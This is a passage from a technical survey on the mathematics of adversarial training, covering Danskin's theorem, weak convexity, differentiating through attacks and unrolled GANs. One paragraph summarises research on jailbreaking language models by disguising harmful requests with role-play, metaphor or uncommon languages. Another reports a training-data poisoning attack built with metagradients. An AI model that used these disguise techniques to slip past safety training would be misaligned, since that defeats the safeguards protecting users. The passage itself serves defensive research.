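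Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published a counterexample to the corollary. They showed that a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the robust loss, whatever the learning rate. One of them, Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course, used an even simpler case:

$$|x|=\max_{-1\le y\le1}xy.$$

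At $x=0$ every reply ties. The reply $y=1$ gives the gradient 1, but $|x|$ does not fall in the direction $-1$.

This refutes the corollary, although the defender cannot improve on $x=0$. The two-parameter example is more worrying. Let $f(x,y)=x_1+2yx_2$ with $y$ between $-1$ and 1, so that $\phi(x)=x_1+2|x_2|$. At the origin, $y=1$ is an optimal reply. A defender who steps against its gradient, $(1,2)$, raises the true worst case, even though a step along $(-1,0)$ would have lowered it.

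### Looking for a direction that lowers every tied loss

Danskin's formula takes a maximum over all the tied replies, so the natural fix is to find more of them. Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method from Latorre and colleagues, computes many maximisers at each step and uses them together to find a descent direction. In the example, a defender who knows both $y=1$ and $y=-1$ can find that $(-1,0)$ lowers both losses. But if the search misses a tied reply, the loss from that reply may still rise. Finding many maximisers also requires more attack runs per training step, and the attack already took most of the computation.

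On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi had a limited advantage over ordinary training against projected gradient ascent. With DDi, networks that had smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the current batch) gained robustness faster early in training and trained more stably. Ordinary training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and the researchers wrote that current theory could not explain why. In his lectures, Cevher said that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter".

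A later test on text also gives reason to be careful about the gains. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and attacked them with small wording changes. Under an attack called TextFooler, an ordinarily trained model classified 17.8% of reviews correctly and a DDi-trained model 56.5%. But the DDi model was almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction, so the attack could barely detect which word changes were helping. Raina and colleagues rescaled the model's outputs to give more ordinary confidence levels, searched for damaging reviews on the rescaled model, and tried those reviews on the original DDi model, whose accuracy fell to 18.4%.

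Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to the step in DDi that normalises the gradient. When they added only that step to ordinary training, accuracy under the same attack rose to 47.2%, but it fell to 18.8% after rescaling. So on text, most of the apparent benefit did not come from finding better descent directions. They tested only text classifiers, so the CIFAR-10 results may have a different explanation.

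There are simpler games in which spreading effort over all the tied attacks is provably the best defence. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, studied attackers who disguise a harmful request to a language model with "skills" such as role-play, metaphor or an uncommon language. The defender has a fixed budget $c$ of effort to divide among $n$ possible combinations of skills. For a single harmful request, and in the simplest version, the effort $r_s$ spent on combination $s$ is also the probability of catching it. The attacker uses the combination with the weakest protection, so the probability that the attack succeeds is

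$$\max_s\,(1-r_s).$$

This is another maximum of functions. The smallest of $n$ numbers is at most their average, so the defender does best to give every combination $c/n$, and the attacker then succeeds with probability $1-c/n$. At this optimum, all the combinations are equally good for the attacker. If the defender moves 0.1 of effort from one combination to another, the attacker switches to the weakened one and its probability of success rises by 0.1. Extra effort on just one combination doesn't help either, because the attacker can use any of the others. The extra effort has to be split equally, and the step given by the shortest subgradient splits it this way.

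The equal split gives little protection when there are many combinations. Take ten skills and a budget of 6. An attacker who uses one skill at a time has 10 options and succeeds 40% of the time. An attacker who combines three has 120 options and succeeds 95% of the time. This assumes that effort against one combination gives no protection against any other, which Wu and colleagues call the conservative case. Their general model uses a matrix to set how much protection carries over, and real safety training surely carries over to some extent. They also proposed showing the attacker false weak points, so that the defender can concentrate its budget on the combination the attacker will pick. This works only while the attacker believes the false signals.

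### Why the ordinary step still makes progress

Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during adversarial training, even though a step against one tied attack can raise the maximum. Part of the explanation is weak convexity, which guarantees that a step can raise $g$ and still bring the defender closer to a better point.

A function $g$ is $L$-weakly convex if at every $x$ there is a vector $u$ such that, for all $x'$,

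$$g(x')\ \ge\ g(x)+\langle u,x'-x\rangle-\frac L2\|x'-x\|^2.$$

Any such $u$ is a subgradient. Without the last term, the condition would be ordinary convexity, which requires the graph to stay above a straight line (or a plane) that touches it at $x$. The last term relaxes this, so the graph only has to stay above a parabola that bends downwards. Equivalently, adding $\tfrac L2\|x\|^2$ makes the function convex.

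Every smooth function whose gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$ is $L$-weakly convex. For example, $-x^2$ is 2-weakly convex. The definition also allows upward-opening kinks like the one in $|x|$, but not downward-opening kinks like the one in $-|x|$, because no parabola, however narrow, can touch that peak from below. This is convenient for the defender, since the kinks in a maximum of smooth functions always open upward, whereas those in a minimum would open downward.

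Fiez and colleagues use the following lemma: if $g_1,\dots,g_k$ are all $L$-weakly convex, then so is their maximum $g$, with the same $L$. To prove it for smooth $g_j$, fix a point $x$ and let $S(x)$ be the set of functions that tie for the maximum there. Choose any nonnegative weights $\lambda_j$ on the tied functions that add up to 1. Then for every $x'$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
g(x')&\ge\sum_{j\in S(x)}\lambda_j\,g_j(x')\\
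&\ge\sum_{j\in S(x)}\lambda_j\Big(g_j(x)+\langle\nabla g_j(x),x'-x\rangle-\frac L2\|x'-x\|^2\Big)\\
&=g(x)+\Big\langle\sum_{j\in S(x)}\lambda_j\nabla g_j(x),\,x'-x\Big\rangle-\frac L2\|x'-x\|^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because a maximum is at least as large as any weighted average. The second applies weak convexity to each function. The last uses the fact that every tied function has the value $g(x)$ at $x$. (The printed proof has $1/(2L)$ where it should have $L/2$.)

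The proof also shows that every weighted average of the tied gradients is a subgradient in this new sense. No other vector is a subgradient. A subgradient $u$ must satisfy $\langle u,d\rangle\le g'(x;d)$ in every direction $d$. By Danskin's formula, $g'(x;d)$ is the largest value of $\langle\nabla g_j(x),d\rangle$ among the tied functions, so any vector outside the set of weighted averages violates this inequality in some direction.

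The lemma doesn't depend on the number of attacks, so adding more does not weaken its guarantee for $g$, provided that each added loss is $L$-weakly convex. Averaging a loss over an attack's random seeds also preserves $L$-weak convexity, because the inequality still holds after averaging.

To see how this helps, let $x'$ be a point with a lower value than $x$, and rearrange the definition:

$$\langle u,x-x'\rangle\ \ge\ g(x)-g(x')-\frac L2\|x-x'\|^2.$$

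If the right-hand side is positive, $u$ points at least partly away from $x'$, and a small enough step against $u$ reduces the distance to $x'$. This holds for *every* subgradient, including the gradient of a single tied attack.

In the two-parameter example the losses are linear, so $L=0$. Let $x'=(-1,0)$, where $g=-1$. A step of size 0.1 from the origin against $(1,2)$ leads to $(-0.1,-0.2)$ and raises $g$ from 0 to 0.3, but it reduces the distance to $x'$ from 1 to about 0.92. The second attack is now the worse one, so the next step goes against $(1,-2)$ and ends at $(-0.2,0)$, where $g=-0.2$. Together, the two steps equal one step of size 0.2 along $(-1,0)$, a direction that lowers both losses and that the defender never had to compute. The jumps in $g$ are proportional to the step size, which is one reason to shorten the steps as training goes on.

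When $L$ is positive, the quadratic term can cancel the gap between $g(x)$ and $g(x')$ if $x'$ is far away, so the argument only works for better points nearby. The usual measure of progress is therefore the Moreau envelope, which is the minimum over all points of $g$ plus a penalty for distance from the current point. Fiez and colleagues rely on an existing result that subgradient steps lower the expected value of this envelope almost monotonically. They describe their method as making monotonic progress, but for these steps the claim applies to the envelope's expected value, and $g$ itself can increase.

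This argument covers smooth losses. Networks with ReLUs are generally not weakly convex, because a ReLU unit with a negative outgoing weight contributes a term like $-\max(0,x)$, which has a kink that weak convexity rules out. The lemma therefore cannot explain why ordinary training beat DDi on those networks.

### When the attack stops short of the maximum

So far the attacker has always found an exact maximiser. Suppose instead that the reply $y$ falls short by some amount $\varepsilon$, so that $f(x,y)=\phi(x)-\varepsilon$, and let $u=\nabla_xf(x,y)$. If $f(\cdot,y)$ is $L$-weakly convex, then

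$$\phi(x')\ \ge\ f(x',y)\ \ge\ \phi(x)-\varepsilon+\langle u,x'-x\rangle-\frac L2\|x'-x\|^2.$$

This is the earlier inequality with $\varepsilon$ subtracted. A small step against $u$ still moves towards $x'$ if $\phi$ is lower at $x'$ by more than $\varepsilon$ plus the quadratic term. A small shortfall therefore does limited harm, even near a tie, where it can change the gradient from $(1,2)$ to $(1,-2)$. If the shortfall is as large as the available improvement, the step is no longer guaranteed to move towards $x'$.

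Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a substantially suboptimal attack can give the defender a misleading subgradient. For example, take a single ReLU, $f(x,y)=\max(0,xy)$, with $y$ between $-1$ and 1, so the true worst case is $\phi(x)=|x|$. At $x=1$ the attacker's best choice is $y=1$, with loss 1. But if the attack starts gradient ascent at $y=-0.5$, where the loss is flat, it never moves and returns a loss of 0. The gradient in $x$ is also 0 there, so the defender stays at $x=1$, although moving to $x=0$ would reduce the worst-case loss to 0.

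Subgradients of functions like these are generally defined as the elements of the Clarke subdifferential, the set of weighted averages of limits of gradients at nearby points. For a maximum of finitely many smooth functions, this is the same set of weighted averages as before. At $x=1$, the Clarke subdifferential of $|x|$ contains only 1. The defender received 0 instead, and so mistook $x=1$ for a stationary point.

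It is hard to measure how often real attacks fall far short of the best reply. Liang and colleagues gave two of the attacks in AutoAttack more iterations than usual, up to 500 on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. The default limits mostly stopped the search too early, and the number of iterations needed varied from image to image. Training attacks are usually shorter still. But a longer search may find only a slightly better reply, and the restart experiment of Mądry and colleagues suggests that the shortfall is often small, at least compared with what other gradient searches would find.

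Mądry and colleagues partly addressed the problem of local maxima by noting that if the attack finds the best reply within some smaller region, Danskin's theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. A toolkit makes a similar restriction explicit, and its maximum over $k$ losses is exact. In the ReLU example, a toolkit containing only the stuck attack gives $g(x)=0$ for every positive $x$, so the correct gradient of $g$ there is 0, but the true worst case at $x=1$ is still 1.

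## Which attack algorithms keep the objective well behaved, and does differentiating through them help?

Ordinary training steps make progress when every loss on the attacker's list is weakly convex, as all smooth losses are. But $g_i(x)=f(x,A_i(x))$ can fail to be smooth even when $f$ is smooth, because the reply $A_i(x)$ also changes with $x$. If a tiny change in the weights makes the attack choose a completely different perturbation, $g_i$ can jump. The attack algorithm therefore has to be smooth as well. The defender also has to decide whether its own gradient should account for how the reply changes with $x$.

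### Smooth algorithms and the total gradient

Fiez and colleagues call an algorithm $A$ smooth if there are constants $G'$ and $L'$ such that, for all $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\|A(x_1)-A(x_2)\|\le G'\|x_1-x_2\|,\qquad \|DA(x_1)-DA(x_2)\|\le L'\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

Here $DA(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of the reply changes with each coordinate of $x$. The first condition limits how fast the reply changes with $x$, and the second limits how fast the Jacobian changes with $x$. If the algorithm is random, both conditions compare runs with the same seed, and therefore the same starting point. In the worked example, $A_1(x)=2-x$ has $G'=1$ and $L'=0$, while $A_2$, which always returns $-1$, has $G'=L'=0$.

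The chain rule gives the gradient of $g(x)=f(x,A(x))$:

$$\nabla g(x)=\nabla_xf(x,A(x))+DA(x)\,\nabla_yf(x,A(x)).$$

The first term is the partial gradient, which holds the attacker's output fixed. The whole sum is the total gradient. Standard adversarial training uses only the partial gradient.

Suppose that $f$ is $G$-Lipschitz and that its gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$. The first term of the total gradient has length at most $G$ and the second at most $G'G$, so $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $G(1+G')$. To see how fast the total gradient can change, move $x$ by a distance $d$. The pair $(x,A(x))$ then moves by at most $(1+G')d$, so $\nabla_xf$ and $\nabla_yf$ each change by at most $L(1+G')d$. The second term is a product, and it changes for two reasons. The change in $\nabla_yf$ contributes at most $G'L(1+G')d$, and the change in $DA$ contributes at most $GL'd$. Adding everything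 up gives the smoothness constant of $g$:

$$L(1+G')+G'L(1+G')+GL'=L(1+G')^2+GL'.$$

If every algorithm in the toolkit has constants no larger than $G'$ and $L'$, the toolkit objective is weakly convex with this same constant. For $A_1$ in the worked example, where $L=4$, the formula gives 16, but the slope of $g_1$ changes at a rate of only 8.

The two gradients differ in the same example. The reply is $y=2-x$, so the partial gradient of $(x-y)^2$ is $2(x-y)=4(x-1)$. The slope in $y$ is $4(1-x)$, and the reply changes at rate $-1$ in $x$, which adds $4(x-1)$. The total gradient is therefore $8(x-1)$, the slope of $g_1(x)=4(x-1)^2$, so using the partial gradient here only halves the step.

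In other games, the partial gradient points the wrong way. Let $f(x,y)=xy-\tfrac34x^2$, with both players choosing from $[-1,1]$, and let the attacker take one ascent step of size 1 from $y=0$. The reply is $A(x)=x$, so $g(x)=\tfrac14x^2$, which is lowest at $x=0$. The total gradient is $x/2$, and a defender who descends along it goes to 0. The partial gradient is $y-\tfrac32x=-x/2$, so a defender who uses it instead moves away from 0 until it reaches 1 or $-1$, where $g$ is highest. The true worst case, $|x|-\tfrac34x^2$, is also lowest at 0, so this defender does badly by either measure.

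### When the attacker is close to its maximum

The attacker in that example stopped far short of its best reply. If an attack reaches a maximum in the interior of the allowed set, $\nabla_yf$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the two gradients agree. At a maximum on a smooth boundary, $\nabla_yf$ may be nonzero, but the reply can only move along the boundary, at right angles to $\nabla_yf$, so the second term is still zero. This is why the defender can hold the best reply fixed, as in Danskin's theorem.

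*Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) analyses gradient estimates when the inner optimisation stops just short of the optimum. It covers minimisation, but reversing the signs gives the same result for an attacker. The partial gradient's error, as an estimate of the gradient of the true worst case, is at most proportional to the distance between the attacker's reply and the best reply. The total gradient's error scales roughly with the square of that distance, provided that the attack's Jacobian also converges.

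In the quadratic game $f(x,y)=xy-\tfrac12y^2$, differentiating through the attack exactly squares the relative error in the gradient. The best reply is $y=x$, so $\phi(x)=\tfrac12x^2$, with gradient $x$. After $t$ ascent steps of size $\eta$ from $y=0$, the reply is $(1-r)x$ with $r=(1-\eta)^t$. The partial gradient is then $(1-r)x$ and the total gradient is $(1-r^2)x$. With $\eta=\tfrac12$ and three steps, $r$ is $1/8$, so the partial gradient is 12.5% too small and the total gradient is 1.6% too small.

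But the total gradient requires a backward pass through the attack, so it typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the attack alone, according to Ablin and colleagues. The defender could instead use that computation to run a longer attack. In the quadratic game, the partial gradient after six steps exactly equals the total gradient after three. More generally, if the attacker's remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step and the total gradient takes at least twice as much computation, a longer attack with the partial gradient does at least as well in the long run.

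The total gradient is more accurate when the attack converges slowly. For example, an attack that uses noisy gradients and a constant step size never fully converges, so the partial gradient's error levels off at a value proportional to the square root of the step size. The total gradient's error levels off at a value proportional to the step size itself, which is smaller when the steps are small. In a full training problem, which involved averaging probability distributions, the total gradient needed fewer inner steps to reach a given accuracy, but the partial gradient reached it in less time.

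These comparisons take the true worst case as the target. If the defender instead wants to minimise the toolkit objective, the total gradient is exact for any number of attack steps, and running more of them changes the objective.

### How strongly gradient ascent reacts to the weights

Gradient ascent is the most common attack, and it turns out to be smooth if $f$ is smooth enough and there is no projection. To see this, differentiate one ascent step, $y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\nabla_yf(x,y_t)$, with respect to $x$:

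$$Dy_{t+1}=(I+\eta\nabla^2_{yy}f)\,Dy_t+\eta\nabla^2_{yx}f.$$

The first term carries forward the sensitivity built up in earlier steps, and the second adds what the new step contributes. The starting point doesn't depend on $x$, so $Dy_0=0$. Both blocks of second derivatives have size at most $L$, which gives

$$\|Dy_{t+1}\|\le(1+\eta L)\|Dy_t\|+\eta L.$$

After $T$ steps, the sensitivity is at most $(1+\eta L)^T-1$, which Fiez and colleagues round up to $G'=(1+\eta L)^T$.

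The shape of $f$ in $y$ can improve this bound greatly. If $f$ is concave in $y$, then $\nabla^2_{yy}f$ has no positive eigenvalues, and for $\eta\le1/L$ the matrix $I+\eta\nabla^2_{yy}f$ does not enlarge anything. Each step then adds at most $\eta L$, and the total is at most $\eta LT$. If $f$ is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least $\alpha$ in every direction of $y$, each step also shrinks the inherited sensitivity by a factor of $1-\eta\alpha$. The sum then never exceeds $L/\alpha$, however long the attack runs. (The printed theorems for the two concave cases leave out the condition on $\eta$, but their proofs need one.)

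Deriving the second constant, $L'$, also requires assuming that the second derivatives of $f$ change at a rate of at most $\rho$. A similar recursion then gives an $L'$ of $4(\rho/L)(1+\eta L)^{2T}$ in general, $(\rho/L)(1+\eta LT)^3$ in the concave case and $4(\rho/L)(L/\alpha)^3$ in the strongly concave case. The table shows the first two cases for $\eta L=0.1$, with $L'$ in multiples of $\rho/L$.

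| Ascent steps $T$ | $G'$, any shape | $G'$, concave | $L'$, any shape | $L'$, concave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1 | 27 | 8 |
| 40 | 45 | 4 | 8,200 | 125 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 10 | 760 million | 1,331 |

The general bound is so large because an attack can start near the bottom of a valley between two peaks, where a small change in $x$ can change which peak the attack climbs. For example, take $f=\tfrac12(x+y)^2$. Each ascent step on $y$ with step size $\eta$ multiplies $x+y$ by $1+\eta$, so from $y=0$ the reply after $T$ steps is $((1+\eta)^T-1)x$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $T=40$, changing $x$ moves the reply about 44 times as far. A bounded loss can't curve upwards forever, so this growth must eventually stop, but it can continue while the attack stays in the valley.

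Fiez and colleagues proved similar bounds for Nesterov's accelerated ascent, which carries over a fraction $1-\theta$ of the previous movement as momentum. The bound on $G'$ is $T(1+\eta L/\theta)^T$. With $\eta L=0.1$ and $\theta=0.1$, it is 10,240 after ten steps, compared with 2.6 for plain ascent. They conjectured that concavity would remove the exponential growth here too, and that the same techniques would cover Adam, which adapts the step size of each coordinate.

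A valid but enormous constant is of little practical use, because the larger the constant, the smaller the step sizes the theory allows. Fiez and colleagues expected the exponential bounds to be far too pessimistic for real problems, and their measurements, described below, give this some support.

### Projection, sign steps, ReLUs and discrete search

The attacks that people actually use on images mostly fail the definition, starting with projection. Let $f=xy$ with $x$ between 0 and 10 and $y$ between 0 and 1. One ascent step from $y=0$ followed by projection gives $y=\min(1,\eta x)$, so the loss is

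$$g(x)=\min(x,\eta x^2).$$

If $\eta$ is greater than $1/10$, the projection starts to act at $x=1/\eta$, inside the defender's range, and the slope there drops from 2 to 1. Fiez and colleagues used this example to show that projected ascent is not smooth. The example also violates weak convexity, which does not allow a kink where the slope drops. A toolkit containing this attack therefore need not have a weakly convex objective.

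Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so the bound on $G'$ still holds, but $L'$ does not exist. This may do little harm to training. For example, descent on $\min(x,\eta x^2)$ passes through the kink and reaches 0. But an image attack has a potential kink wherever a change in the weights brings one more pixel to its limit, and the theory gives no guarantee for such an objective. The 2021 version of the paper by Fiez and colleagues listed projected gradient ascent among the problems for future work.

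Sign steps are worse, because the attacker's reply itself jumps. In the attack of Mądry and colleagues, a pixel's movement reverses abruptly when the loss's slope with respect to that pixel changes sign. Let $f=xy+y^3$, and let the attacker take one sign step of size $0.5$ from $y=0$. The reply is $-0.5$ for small negative $x$ and $0.5$ for small positive $x$, so the loss jumps by $0.25$, from about $-0.125$ to about $0.125$, as $x$ increases through $0$.

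Between jumps, a sign attack's reply stays constant as $x$ changes. Its Jacobian is therefore zero wherever it exists, even after many steps and projections, and the total gradient equals the partial gradient. So differentiating through the standard attack on image classifiers adds nothing, because the partial gradient is already the exact slope of $g$ almost everywhere, although this slope contains no information about the jumps.

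ReLU networks cause jumps in the loss even when the attack uses plain gradient steps. For example, an attack on a single ReLU, $f=\max(0,x+y)$, might take one ascent step of size $\eta$ from $y=0$. If $x$ is negative, the slope in $y$ is zero, so the attack stays at $y=0$ and the loss is 0. If $x$ is positive, the slope is 1, so the attack moves to $y=\eta$ and the loss is $x+\eta$. The loss therefore jumps by $\eta$ as $x$ passes zero. Smooth activations avoid this problem.

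Discrete attacks, such as changing the words of a text, also have replies that stay constant and then jump. The objective still stays well behaved if the attack tries every entry on a fixed list of $m$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest loss. Such an attack is equivalent to a toolkit of $m$ constant algorithms, each with $G'=L'=0$, so its loss is a maximum of smooth functions whenever $f$ is smooth. A greedy search, which settles on one word before trying the next, does not guarantee this, because a small change in $x$ can alter the first choice and so lead to a very different final text.

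One way to get a useful gradient for a discrete choice is to replace it temporarily with a continuous one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues did this in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) to choose which examples to train a model on. The number of copies of each example is a whole number, so the loss has no derivative with respect to it. They gave every example a small extra weight at one chosen training step and computed how the final loss would change with that weight. The sign of this derivative determined whether to add or remove a copy. The method chose good training sets, but the gradient is for the continuous problem, so a guarantee for that problem doesn't automatically apply to the discrete one.

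### What happened when Fiez and colleagues trained this way

Fiez and colleagues first tested the method on the Dirac-GAN, a GAN reduced to two numbers. All the real data lie at 0, the generator outputs a single number $x$, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope $y$. The loss is

$$f(x,y)=-\log(1+e^{-xy})-\log2,$$

and the generator should learn $x=0$. With ordinary simultaneous or alternating gradient steps, the two players circle around this solution and never reach it. In the new method the discriminator started afresh before each generator step, at a random $y$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and took ten ascent steps of size 0.01. The generator now moved steadily to 0. It also reached 0 with the partial gradient, but more slowly.

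A short calculation explains the difference in speed. Near $x=0$, the slope of $f$ in $y$ is about $x/2$, so $T$ steps of size $\eta$ add about $\eta Tx/2$ to the starting value of $y$. If the average starting value is $\bar y_0$, the average gradients are approximately

$$\text{partial: }\tfrac12\big(\bar y_0+\tfrac12\eta Tx\big),\qquad\text{total: }\tfrac12\big(\bar y_0+\eta Tx\big).$$

With $\bar y_0=0$, the total gradient is twice the partial gradient. Doubling the generator's learning rate would have sped up the partial method by about the same amount, without a backward pass through the discriminator's steps.

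In a second, more informative version of the test, the discriminator started at points between $-0.5$ and 1, averaging 0.25, and took 100 steps. Neither method reached 0, but the total gradient came much closer. By the formulas above, the partial gradient vanishes near $x=-0.5$ and the total gradient near $x=-0.25$. The total gradient found the minimum of $g$, but the lopsided starting points had moved that minimum away from 0. With 1,000 steps, the starting point hardly mattered, and both methods reached the correct solution.

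The next test was a small GAN that had to reproduce eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, a task on which standard training often fails. Both networks used ReLUs. The discriminator restarted from random weights before every generator update and took 15 steps of gradient ascent. After 150,000 generator updates, all ten runs had recovered all eight clusters. When the discriminator used Adam instead, seven of ten runs came reasonably close and three failed. Fiez and colleagues reported no runs with the partial gradient on this task, so the stability could come from restarting the discriminator, differentiating through its steps, or both.

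For the adversarial training experiments, they trained a convolutional network on MNIST. The attack took ten steps of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 4. They dropped the projection and the sign so that the attack would fit their theory, but the network still contained ReLUs and max pooling (a layer that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values), which the theorems do not cover. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training using either the partial or the total gradient, running each method five times for 100 passes over the data.

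Fiez and colleagues then attacked the trained networks with 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps at the same learning rate, with other combinations of step count and learning rate, and with Adam. Both forms of adversarial training made the network much more robust than ordinary training did, including against attacks it hadn't trained on. Training with the total gradient worked better than training with the partial gradient. The results can't be compared directly with those of Mądry and colleagues, because the accuracies were published only as curves and the attacks had no fixed limit on perturbation size.

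Each method made the same number of passes, so the total-gradient method also used more computation, which Fiez and colleagues put at twice as much per update. They did not test whether a partial-gradient defender would have done as well with twice as many attack steps, as the work of Ablin and colleagues suggests it might.

More importantly, the MNIST experiment trained against a single attack algorithm. With $k=1$, there is no maximum over several losses and no tie between attacks. The experiment therefore tests whether robustness to one attack carries over to others and whether the total gradient helps, but not training on the toolkit objective that motivated the theory. The GAN experiments also used only one algorithm at a time.

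To check the exponential bounds, Fiez and colleagues saved the MNIST network after 25, 50, 75 and 100 passes. For each saved network, they ran attacks of 20 to 100 steps on 100 batches of images and measured the length of the total gradient. This length did not grow exponentially with the number of steps, either at the training attack's learning rate of 4 or at a learning rate of 1. The result is encouraging, but it is indirect evidence about $G'$ because the Jacobian enters the total gradient multiplied by $\nabla_yf$. Near a peak, $\nabla_yf$ is small and can hide a large Jacobian. The measurement also gives no information about $L'$, the constant that grows fastest in the bounds.

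### Unrolled GANs and learning about the opponent

Differentiating through an opponent's steps predates this theory. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues computed each generator update by simulating $K$ steps of the discriminator's training and following the total gradient of the loss at the end. The real discriminator then took one ordinary step and continued from there. The method of Fiez and colleagues does not carry a discriminator over from one generator update to the next.

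Metz and colleagues called the second term of the total gradient the missing term, because standard GAN training leaves it out. Without it, the generator does best against a fixed discriminator by producing only the sample that the discriminator rates most real. This pushes the generator towards mode collapse, in which a GAN's output covers only a few kinds of data. The missing term accounts for how the discriminator's updates depend on the generator. If the generator concentrates on one sample, the discriminator learns to reject that sample, and the generator's loss rises. The term is zero for $K=0$, when no discriminator updates are simulated, and approaches zero again as $K$ grows and the discriminator nears a local maximum.

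Unrolling had a large effect on diversity in networks that were prone to collapse. One test used images made of three MNIST digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced an average of 31 combinations without unrolling, 65 with one step, 236 with five and 327 with ten. With a discriminator half the generator's size, the corresponding averages were 628, 524, 732 and 817. Networks of a more usual size produced all 1,000 without unrolling. A single unrolled step made the colours of generated digits less faithful to the training data, and Metz and colleagues suspected that oscillations in training were the cause.

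They also tested the effect of the missing term by leaving it out. On a ring of eight clusters like the one above, they updated the generator using the simulated discriminator but without backpropagating through the simulated steps, and this performed worse than the full method. The result is more direct evidence for the total gradient than the cluster experiment of Fiez and colleagues, although the task was a toy problem and the discriminator carried over between updates.

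Opponent-aware learning applies the same idea to games in which several players learn at once. Fiez and colleagues trace the modern work to a 2010 method by Zhang and Lesser, in which each player predicts the other's next gradient step and responds to the prediction. A later method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), accounts for how a player's own choice changes the opponent's next step. Both methods approximate the effect of the predicted step to first order, and the gradient of that approximation has two correction terms. Zhang and Lesser keep the term that treats the opponent's step as fixed, while LOLA keeps the term that captures how that step responds to the player's choice.

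In a zero-sum game the two correction terms are equal, so the methods coincide. On $f=xy$, a defender who expects an ascent step of size $\gamma$ uses the gradient $y+\gamma x$ instead of $y$, and the attacker uses $x-\gamma y$ instead of $x$. The added terms pull both players towards zero. With $\gamma=\eta=0.1$, each simultaneous step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by about 0.995, so the players spiral inwards, whereas without the added terms they would spiral outwards. The original LOLA work did not prove convergence. A later analysis proved it only near stable solutions, for Zhang and Lesser's method and for a blend of the two. Players in these methods also keep learning from their current parameters, so their objective changes over time, whereas an attacker who restarts gives the defender a fixed function $g$ to minimise.

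### The cost of differentiating through a long run

Backpropagating through an attack normally requires keeping every intermediate step in memory. This is manageable for ten steps on a small network, but some attackers, such as a discriminator trained to completion, run for thousands of steps. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that backpropagating through a full training run of even a toy MNIST model would need terabytes of storage if the software recorded every elementary operation.

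Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores far less by repeating parts of the run. It divides training into $k$ segments, saves only the state at the start of each, and reruns a segment when the backward pass needs its intermediate states, splitting that segment again in the same way. For $T$ steps, it stores on the order of $k\log_kT$ states and runs the training $1+\log_kT$ times. With $k=4$ and 1,024 steps, that is about 20 stored states and six runs. The gradients are exact, and the method works for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

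However, Engstrom and colleagues found that for standard training procedures, even exact gradients were often infinite and of little use for optimisation. The cause was a lack of smoothness, and Fiez and colleagues require an attack algorithm to be smooth. Engstrom and colleagues measured smoothness by training three models with slightly different settings, spaced evenly along a random direction, and checking whether the weights changed in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. This takes three training runs and no backpropagation through them, so a defender could use the same test to check whether an attack is smooth enough to differentiate through.

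Training a small CIFAR-10 network became much smoother after modest changes, including widening the network, moving batch normalisation in front of the activations and scaling down the final output. The smoothest versions lost little accuracy, and gradients through their training were much more effective. An attacker who could corrupt a small fraction of the training data used such gradients to lower a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. Here the attacker differentiates through the defender's training, the reverse of the arrangement discussed so far, but the result shows that gradients through long training runs can be useful.

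There is a separate difficulty for a defender who wants the gradient of the true worst case. A longer attack brings the reply closer to the maximum, but the estimated Jacobian can get worse before it gets better. Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, named this effect and analysed it for quadratic objectives. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis to any smooth algorithm whose steps shrink the distance between two replies by at least a constant factor $c<1$. If the reply starts at distance $e_0$ from its limit and the Jacobian's initial error is $J_0$, the Jacobian's error after $t$ steps is at most

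$$c^tJ_0+t\,c^{t-1}\,\Gamma e_0,$$

where $\Gamma$ depends on how quickly the algorithm's own derivatives change. The first term always shrinks. The factor $t\,c^{t-1}$ in the second term rises first. For $c=0.9$ it grows from 1 at the first step to 3.9 at about the tenth, and takes roughly 35 steps to fall back below 1. This is only an upper bound, so the actual error need not rise, but Mehmood and colleagues observed the rise in experiments with gradient descent.

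Their first remedy is to leave the early steps out of the derivative. They estimate that backpropagating through a step takes three to four times as much computation as running it, so skipping backpropagation for the early steps allows a longer run. At a factor of three, running and differentiating 500 steps takes as much computation as running 800 steps and differentiating only the last 400. The second remedy is a warm start, in which each run begins from the previous run's result and so avoids most of the early phase.

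Both remedies assume that the limit of the attack is what matters. For the toolkit objective, the correct Jacobian is that of the reply the attack actually returns, so the curse does not arise. Leaving out the early steps would introduce an error, because the result would no longer be the gradient of $g$. A warm start makes the reply depend on the whole history of training, so $g$ is no longer a function of $x$ alone. Restarting avoids this but takes a lot of computation. Fiez and colleagues named the repeated ascent steps from a fresh discriminator as the main obstacle to applying their method to large GANs, and suggested starting each time from the same pretrained network. Such a fixed starting point keeps $g$ well defined and could shorten each run.

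## What can be found by minimising such a maximum, and how fast?

A neural network's toolkit objective is nonconvex, so no known method reliably finds its lowest value. Researchers instead aim for a stationary point, where zero is a subgradient. In a finite number of steps, a method usually gets only near such a point, so a guarantee needs some measure of how near.

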